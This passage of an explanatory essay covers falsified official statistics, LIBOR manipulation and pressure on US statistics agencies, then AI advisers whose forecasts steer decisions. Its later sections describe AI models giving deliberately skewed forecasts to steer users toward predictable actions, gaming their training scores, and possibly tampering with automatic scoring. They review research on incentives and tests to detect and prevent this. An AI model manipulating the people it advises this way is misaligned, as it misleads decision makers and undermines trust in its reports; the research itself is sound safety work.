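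Political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared Chinese provinces' reported growth with their electricity use and found that the gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed. For a long time, the provinces' reported GDPs also added up to more than the national total. In 2017, Liaoning's governor admitted that local governments there had falsified their fiscal figures from 2011 to 2014. China's national statistics bureau has since taken over calculating provincial GDP.

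Satellite measurements of light at night allow a similar comparison between countries, because growing economies usually give off more light. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, found that the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* gives averages from an early version of the study. Between 1992 and 2008, lights grew by about 5% a year in both free and unfree countries, but reported GDP grew by 3.57% a year in free countries and 4.46% in unfree ones.

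The published estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so an autocracy growing at 2% would report 2.7%. An earlier draft put the exaggeration in the most authoritarian countries at 15% to 30%, which shows how much the estimate depends on the data and method.

The main objection is that night-time lights may relate to GDP differently in autocracies for reasons other than falsification. A new oil field or army contract, for example, may add to GDP without adding much light. The older satellites also produced blurred images and could not distinguish between levels of brightness in the centres of large cities. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) reports that differences in economic structure, urbanisation and access to electricity do not explain the result, but some unmeasured difference might.

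The timing of the gap is harder to explain without falsification. The gap is larger before elections, in years of low growth, and after a country becomes too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid and so no longer gains by looking poor. Martínez also told the Harris School of Public Policy that the exaggeration is concentrated in government spending and public investment. Autocracies seem to report trade accurately because their trading partners publish figures for the same goods. This is good evidence that falsification is common among autocracies, but the gap is an average, so it does not show that any particular country falsified its figures.

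Statisticians can also check the digits of reported figures for signs that they were made up. In many kinds of economic data, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern that people who invent figures tend not to reproduce. In 2011, Bernhard Rauch and colleagues applied this test to the accounts of EU countries and found that Greece's deviated most, but Greece's misreporting was already widely known. The test can also miss false figures, since an official could pass it by multiplying every true figure by a third.

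### Traders who moved LIBOR

None of these officials is known to have bet on the numbers they changed, but the bankers who manipulated LIBOR had bets on it. LIBOR was an interest rate that determined payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, a panel of banks stated the rate at which they thought they could borrow. The dollar rate was typically the average of 16 banks' answers after the four highest and four lowest were dropped.

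A single bank could still move this average slightly. If its answer was among the middle eight and it raised that answer by 0.01 percentage points without leaving the group, LIBOR rose by an eighth as much. On three-month contracts covering $100 billion, that is worth $312,500. Traders at several banks therefore asked the colleagues who submitted the rates to raise or lower them slightly, depending on which suited the traders that day. During the financial crisis, some banks also reported low rates to avoid looking desperate for money.

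The requests at Barclays went back to 2005. In 2008, *The Wall Street Journal* compared banks' answers with the price of insurance against their default and found that some of the answers seemed too low. Barclays reached the first large settlement in 2012, paying about £290 million, and other banks followed. Proving that individual traders had committed a crime was harder, because a bank could honestly give a range of estimates of its borrowing costs. A US appeals court overturned two traders' convictions in 2022 because prosecutors had not shown that the submissions were false. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known LIBOR trader, because the judge had misdirected the jury.

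LIBOR's history weakens the case for protecting a welfare measure by taking the median of several agencies' figures. Discarding extreme answers limits how far one participant can move the result, but large enough bets make even a tiny movement worthwhile. Regulators mostly replaced LIBOR with rates based on actual transactions, which are harder to skew than opinions.

### Pressure on American statistics

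On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed that the figures were "rigged". CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* explains that the bureau routinely revises its estimates as more employers answer its survey, although these revisions were unusually large.

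No one has shown that the figures were falsified, either by McEntarfer or under her successors. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination amid opposition from some Republicans. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, notes that the bureau had published job losses in several months since McEntarfer's dismissal. Hours before the vote, the bureau issued its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to her dismissal. In December, it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November and lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). These figures are unfavorable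 to the government, so it is unlikely that the government controlled them.

The accusation may have done harm anyway. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, compared how often newspapers mentioned uncertainty about economic policy in the weeks before and after the dismissal. From the increase, they estimate a loss of roughly $20 billion in output, compared with the bureau's annual budget of $704 million. The estimate is very rough, because a weak jobs report and new tariffs came in the same days and could also have made people uncertain. Erica Groshen is also a former BLS commissioner.

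Underfunding is a more immediate threat to the data. Mint's *US jobs report* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' funding has fallen by well over 20% since 2010 after inflation. Fewer people answer its surveys, and the monthly jobs figure now has a margin of error of about 122,000 either way. The bureau could not collect household data during the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, so there is no official unemployment rate for October. A decision market that settled on that rate would have needed another rule for paying its traders.

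The bureau also released some inflation and employment data at the wrong time in 2024, according to an inspector general's report described in *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026). Such mistakes leave the statistic accurate but could let a few traders bet on a result they have already seen.

In August 2026, the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The policy covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which computes American GDP, but not the BLS. A separate federal rule still requires statistical agencies to be impartial. The change makes future interference easier, but it is not evidence that any has occurred.

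### Detection and settlement

In Argentina, Greece and China, the people who gained from a false statistic could produce it themselves or put pressure on those who produced it. Outsiders could expose the false statistics because the activity being measured also left evidence elsewhere, but official confirmation usually took years.

| Measure | Independent evidence | Time until public doubt | Time until an official finding |
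|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's CPI, from January 2007 | Private, provincial and online prices | Under a year | 4½ years |
| Greece's deficit for 2009 | Eurostat's inspections of the accounts | Before the year ended | About a year |
| Liaoning's fiscal figures, from 2011 | Electricity use, for growth figures | Doubts about its GDP came earlier | About 6 years |
| LIBOR, from 2005 | Prices of insurance against default | About 3 years | About 7 years |

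Many decision markets would have paid out long before the IMF found Argentina in breach. OldTek's contracts settle after a year, and Hanson's quickest version of futarchy needs only the next year's figures. A contract on Argentina's official 2008 inflation would have settled in early 2009, more than two years before the IMF's finding.

Detecting the falsification early would not have helped much if the contract settled on INDEC's figure. Most informed Argentines already distrusted the index in 2008, and a trader who knew the true rate would have lost money by betting on it. To use the independent evidence, the contract would have had to name another source in advance or let a court replace the official number. Waiting for revisions would have been enough in Greece, where the deficit figure became more accurate within a year, but not in Argentina.

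These cases can't show how often a welfare measure would be corrupted, because they include only the frauds that someone discovered. Martínez's study avoids that problem, but only for autocracies, and futarchy's supporters mostly have democracies in mind.

None of these measures automatically chose a policy, either. If GDP decided which laws passed, every industry with a bill before the market would have a reason to influence the statistics office, and far more would be at stake than Argentina's government had in any one month's CPI. But traders would also have much more money at stake in each figure. Those who lost money because of a false figure would pay for the kind of investigation that Cavallo ran from a university, while those who profited would pay to keep the falsification hidden.

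## AI advisers whose forecasts steer decisions

An AI model that forecasts the results of each available action is in much the same position as a trader in a decision market. Its training reward corresponds to the trader's profit, and the person who acts on its advice to the decision rule. If a company runs whichever marketing campaign its model rates higher, the model's forecasts determine which campaign's sales figures are later used to score them.

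A model may also have a stake in the decision, because training can leave it with preferences. For example, if people rated its earlier answers by how much they liked them, it may have learned to favour plans that its users already support. But a model can steer decisions even without such a preference. Forecasts score better when the chosen action has predictable results, so training can reinforce forecasts that lead people to choose such actions.

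Safety researchers have studied this problem mainly in "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle still affects the world whenever people act on its answers.

### When a forecast changes its own odds

The simplest case is a single forecast with no list of actions. Suppose a model publishes the chance that a city's petrol stations will run dry this week. Drivers who see a high number fill their tanks early, so if the model reports p, the true chance becomes

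0.30 + 0.25p

This forecast is performative, meaning it changes the probability of what it forecasts. Only a report of 40% is self-consistent, because 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.40. But 40% does not earn the best score. The table uses the quadratic score with b set to 1,000 points.

| Report | True chance after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37.5% | 520 |
| 35% | 38.75% | 522.5 |
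| 40% | 40% | 520 |
| 45% | 41.25% | 512.5 |

The best report is 35%, which is 3.75 percentage points too low. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast receives more points when the true chance is further from 50%. Reporting 35% lowers the true chance to 38.75%, and an honest forecast of that chance would receive 525.3 points. The error in the report reduces this by 2.8 points to 522.5, which is still more than 520.

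In this example, the steering happens to do some good because it makes shortages slightly rarer. If drivers were more nervous and the true chance of a shortage were 0.45 + 0.25p, the self-consistent report would be 60%, but the best-scoring report would be 65%, which would make shortages more common.

When a forecast influences the outcome more strongly, the best-scoring report can be much less accurate. If the true chance of a shortage is 0.16 + 0.6p, where p is the reported chance, the self-consistent report is again 40%, but a report of 0% scores best, even though the chance of a shortage is then 16%.

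Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper score avoids this problem. For any such score and any self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, the public could respond in a way that makes a different report score higher. If the public's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that a self-consistent forecast of this kind scores best is zero.

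They also limit how large the error can be. Let s be the most that the true chance can move for each point that the report moves, which is 0.25 in the petrol example. With two outcomes and the quadratic score, the best-scoring report p is wrong by at most

s × |p − 0.5|

For a report of 35%, this is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 points, which matches the error in the example. When s is below one, the distance from the self-consistent report is at most this error divided by 1 − s. Here that limit is 3.75 / 0.75 = 5 points, the distance between 35% and 40%.

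The error can never exceed half of s, or 12.5 points here. With the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, the error can't exceed about 5.6 points. Using this score makes little difference in the petrol example, where the best report under it is about 35.4%.

Some forecasts have several self-consistent answers. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's model predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the true chance after a report of p is

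p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Honest reports of 10% and 90% both earn 820 points on average, so the quadratic score gives an honest model no reason to prefer the 10% report, which makes a run unlikely. A model that maximises its score would instead report that a run is certain. By this formula, that raises the true chance of a run to 94.6% and earns 892 points on average.

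With two outcomes, a developer can make the error arbitrarily small by using a score whose stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability. But holding the error to one percentage point when s is 0.25 requires a score that penalizes a small mistake near 67% about 65 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. For a tenth of a point, the ratio is more than a billion billion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has exponentially uneven stakes, and they warn that a model trained on one may forecast badly where the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

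They also simulated 1,000 random responses to forecasts with five possible outcomes, and 948 produced a result in time. The average error was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another, and in a quarter of the runs the error was equivalent to almost ten points or more. The error's correlation with the strength of the forecast's influence was only 0.31, so a weak influence doesn't guarantee a small error. These are toy models, and nobody knows how strongly the public responds to most real forecasts.

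Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scores can reward a forecaster for using a two-outcome forecast to manipulate the outcome. In Chan's model, which also includes audits, a simple class of scores removes this incentive.

### Forecasts for each possible response

When a forecast steers a decision, sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, consider a government that imposes social distancing whenever a model puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. If distancing always works and an outbreak is otherwise certain, a high forecast prevents the outbreak and a low one lets it happen, so every forecast is wrong. The model can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each choice, predicting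 many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government does, as long as they affect the outbreak only through the government's choice.

But conditional forecasts bring back the problem of untested actions, because each forecast can be checked only if its action is taken. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a navigation model can falsely forecast a severe jam there, send drivers to Route B, and earn a better score for an accurate forecast of Route B. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores cannot in general prevent this kind of steering when the developer knows nothing about how people respond to the forecasts, even if every action always has some chance of being taken.

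Inverse-probability scoring still works when every action has some chance of being chosen, but a developer whose model advises thousands of drivers would have to estimate how many follow the advice. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the required weights without bias.

They propose removing the advantage of easy questions directly. Suppose n similar cities all receive the same forecast p, and the event happens in a share m of them. The model's penalty is

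(p − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

On average, this penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, however predictable the event is. In the petrol example, the self-consistent report of 40% has an average penalty of zero, and a report of 35% has a small positive penalty.

The formula needs at least two results for each action taken, so it can't score a one-off decision such as whether OldTek should dismiss its chief executive. It also gives the model no incentive to report its real estimates for actions that nobody takes. A false forecast for Route A would no longer improve the navigation model's score, but it would still carry no penalty on average. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an average penalty of zero.

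Another method pays the model whatever the decision maker gains, plus a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference in gain between any two actions, the model has a reason to recommend the best action and forecast its result accurately. Boeken and colleagues assume a known minimum gap between actions, which lets them avoid Oesterheld and Conitzer's result on decision scoring rules, which had seemed to rule this method out. That assumption can fail in practice because two actions can be almost equally good. The developer also has to measure the decision maker's gain, which brings back the difficulties of choosing a welfare measure.

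### Two advisers who compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a method that doesn't require measuring the gain. At least two models forecast the result of every action, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. With two models, the payoffs are zero-sum. The decision maker uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

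In the example of the two marketing campaigns, where A has a 50% chance and B has a 25% chance, a symmetric score rewards a single model for talking the company out of A. Suppose a second model reports both chances honestly, and the score is quadratic with b set to 1,000 points. If the first model claims that A has only a 10% chance, the company still runs A because of the second model's forecast, and the first model loses 320 points. If the first model claims that B has a 60% chance, the company runs B, and the first model loses 245 points.

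A model no longer gains by steering the company to the more predictable campaign, because that would raise both models' scores equally. The models also cannot profit by lying together, since their scores always add up to zero and each could gain by breaking the agreement. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all the models forecast its result honestly, and that no other kind of symmetric score achieves this. Hudson concludes that a developer is unlikely to create an incentive for honesty by accident.

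A decision market also subtracts another forecaster's score, yet its last trader can profit by exaggerating. Joint scoring removes this incentive in Hudson's analysis, which assumes that every model knows the true chances. In the earlier market, A's chance is 80% and B's is 75%. Suppose the second model mistakenly reports 20% for B. If the first model reports honestly, the company runs A and neither model gains. If the first model instead reports just over 80% for B, the company runs B and the first model earns 15 cents, as the last trader did. Joint scoring therefore gives much less protection when one model knows something the other doesn't. Hudson calls this the main open theoretical question.

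Joint scoring can find the best action without any random choice, which is an advantage over inverse-probability scoring when some actions would be disastrous. If the decision maker also wants honest forecasts for the runners-up, she can randomise only among actions she would be willing to take.

The list of actions also has to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks a model only which restaurant to visit. The model could still influence what the professor orders, perhaps by predicting a disappointing meal so that the professor picks something cheap. A longer list leaves less room for this influence, and repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other can find the best of 1,024 options in ten rounds.

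Hudson tested joint scoring in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. A model that trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because it had steered her toward predictable ones. Its forecasts across all the actions got worse, and her results stopped improving. When models competed, their forecasts across all the actions and her results both kept improving.

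In a second experiment, competition reduced steering that a model had already learned. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, competition reduced steering faster than removing the reward for influence did.

These results show that the incentive can work during training, but the test was favourable in two ways. First, the simulated decision maker gave every action some chance of being chosen, which itself encourages accurate forecasts for all of them. Second, the forecasts differed because parts of one model were randomly switched off, which is a weak test of what happens when two advisers have different information.

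### Training on forecasts that nobody reads

In an earlier proposal, a model earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a system that occasionally hides an answer at random, waits for the result and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the model's reward is zero. In symbols, the reward is

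R = I × S

The model's reward is an ordinary proper score if the system hides its answer, and zero otherwise. The model cannot raise this reward by influencing readers, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. The automatic scoring has to be secure, though, or the model could raise its reward by tampering with the scoring.

The forecast then gives the probability that would hold if nobody read it. In the petrol example, suppose the chance of a shortage is 30% if the city gets no forecast. The model reports 30%, drivers read the report, and the chance rises to 37.5%. The report is off by 7.5 percentage points, twice the error of the report that maximises the ordinary score.

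Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 on its own therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for those that people read. The self-consistent forecast for this company was 10.5, since it would have made 10.5 if people had read that forecast.

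When a disaster is preventable, a forecast that assumes nobody will read it can be more useful than one that accounts for how readers will respond. City officials who ask about flooding want to know what will happen if they do nothing, so that they can prove the forecast wrong by preventing the damage.

This method resembles markets that settle a small random share of their bets, but the decision maker only has to decide without the model's help instead of sometimes taking a random action. That promise is usually easier to keep, though it would be hard if the hidden answer might be an urgent warning.

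However, hiding a forecast doesn't show what each action would cause. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment in the hidden cases, or there is no result to score the forecast against. To compare two treatments, hospitals have to try both, and they should assign them at random so that the sicker patients don't all get the same one.

Rare scoring also makes training slow. If the system hides one answer in 1,000, it takes ten million questions to produce 10,000 scored answers. The user also can't just ask a second model whenever the first model's answer is hidden. If the first model learned this pattern in training, it would forecast what happens when people read the second model's answer.

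*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests a variation in which answers disappear only in the imagined world the model uses for planning, so users would receive every answer. The protection would depend on the developer's control over how the model plans, which is harder to check than whether a system hid an answer.

### AI forecasters and traders so far

Most of the figures on real AI forecasters measure accuracy. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) summarises a 2024 benchmark on which leading models had an average squared error of 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't. The general public scored about 0.121 and the best human forecasters 0.096. Those models are now two years old, so current ones are probably more accurate.

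Foresight Arena is a platform, built by the paper's two authors, where AI agents forecast questions from Polymarket. Each agent submits sealed forecasts and reveals them after a deadline. The platform compares the agent's squared error with that of the market price at the deadline. It takes about 350 settled questions to reliably detect an improvement of 0.02 over the market, and about four times as many to detect one of 0.01. The paper's abstract describes its results as a simulation, so they are not evidence of how well real models forecast.

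Sealed forecasts are good for measuring accuracy because nobody can copy them and they can't move the price they are compared with. But a model that steers its readers when its forecasts are public could still do very well on such a test, because nobody reads its sealed forecasts before the deadline.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six leading AI models real money to trade for 57 days, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% of their funds on the exchange Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. This difference suggests that factors besides forecasting skill, such as when the models traded and how much they bet, affected the results. The losses are also weak evidence about manipulation, because a trader can gain more from influencing a decision than it loses on the trades.

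A developer could test for steering by comparing a model's published forecasts with what happened. In the petrol example, a shortage would follow a forecast of 35% in 38.75% of cases. She would need about 1,300 similar forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this small at the 5% significance level. Even then, the gap would not prove steering, because a model that ignored its own influence would also report too low a number.

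A better test for conditional advice would change one action and check whether the forecast for another changes. The developer could give the model the same facts about campaign A twice, but make campaign B's result easier to predict the second time. An honest forecast for A should stay the same unless B's details reveal something about both campaigns. If the forecast for A gets worse anyway, the model may be steering the company toward B.

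### Whether training rewards steering

One objection is that a model trained only on past events would not learn to steer outcomes. When the model forecast a past election in training, the result was already fixed, so the forecast could not change it, and training rewarded only accuracy. The model might be wrong about its influence on a future election, but training would not have taught it to exploit that influence.

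Depending on the training method, the incentive can return once developers train the model on the results of forecasts that people have read. In ordinary supervised training, the developer takes the result as given and adjusts the model toward the forecast that would have scored better for that result. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this pushes the model toward a self-consistent forecast.

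In the petrol example, if the model first reports 50%, shortages happen 42.5% of the time, so the developer adjusts the report to 42.5%. That lowers the true chance to 40.6%, and the next adjustment lowers it to 40.2%. The report approaches 40%, even though 35% would score better, because each adjustment ignores how the report changes the chance of a shortage.

In many forms of reinforcement learning, the model tries various reports and the developer reinforces those that score well. Because the scores include the report's effect on the result, this method pushes the model toward 35%. Supervised training can indirectly have the same effect. If a developer tries many versions of the training process and keeps the one with the highest total score, she may select one that produces a model that steers the result.

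In the petrol example, a model would struggle to learn to steer by trial and error alone. Reporting 35% earns only 2.5 points more than reporting 40%, while individual scores vary by hundreds of points. The model would need about 155,000 forecasts at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the bank example, steering earns 72 points more than the honest forecasts, so a model could learn it much faster.

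Hudson describes how a model could start steering decisions without being trained on its own influence. It might compare the expected scores of possible forecasts before choosing one. It might also learn from historical data to pursue high scores, then recognise after deployment that its forecasts can change the result. Competition between companies could have a similar effect if customers prefer the adviser with the best record and never see what would have happened under the actions it advised against.

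The objection is therefore a good reason to trust a model trained on old data more than one trained by reinforcement on its recent advice. But old data become less useful as the world changes, so developers will be tempted to train on new results. They can lower the risk by using supervised training and scoring some forecasts that nobody has read.

### Where the comparison with a market fails

A prediction market has many traders, which limits what each can gain by steering. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market whose forecast is an average of the traders' reports, weighted by their capital. A trader with 1% of the capital has 1% of the influence on the result, and the limit on her error shrinks in the same proportion. If every trader is small, the market's forecast is close to self-consistent. A company with a single AI adviser lacks this protection, and asking ten copies of the same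 model wouldn't help much if they all steered in the same direction.

Traders who run out of money also have to stop trading, while a model that scores poorly can keep forecasting. Large payments are less of a problem for a developer than for a market's sponsor, because the developer can multiply a training reward by 1,000, as inverse-probability scoring may require, without paying anyone. But training a model on rewards that are large and rare takes a great many examples.

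The developer can also change what a model is rewarded for, whereas an exchange cannot change a trader's outside interests. If the developer knew how strongly the model favoured one action, she could deduct that amount from its reward, as Boutilier's mayor did with the forecaster's kickback. But she doesn't know how much reward a learned preference is worth, and the model's own report of it may be unreliable.

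The proofs assume that a forecaster maximises her payment. A developer can work out from a scoring rule which forecasts training will reinforce, but the trained model may not maximise its score on new kinds of question, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge. So whether the scoring rule is flawed or perfect, the model may either forecast honestly or steer the decision. The developer can at least test for steering more directly than OldTek could with its chief executive, by giving the model thousands of invented decisions and changing one detail at a time.
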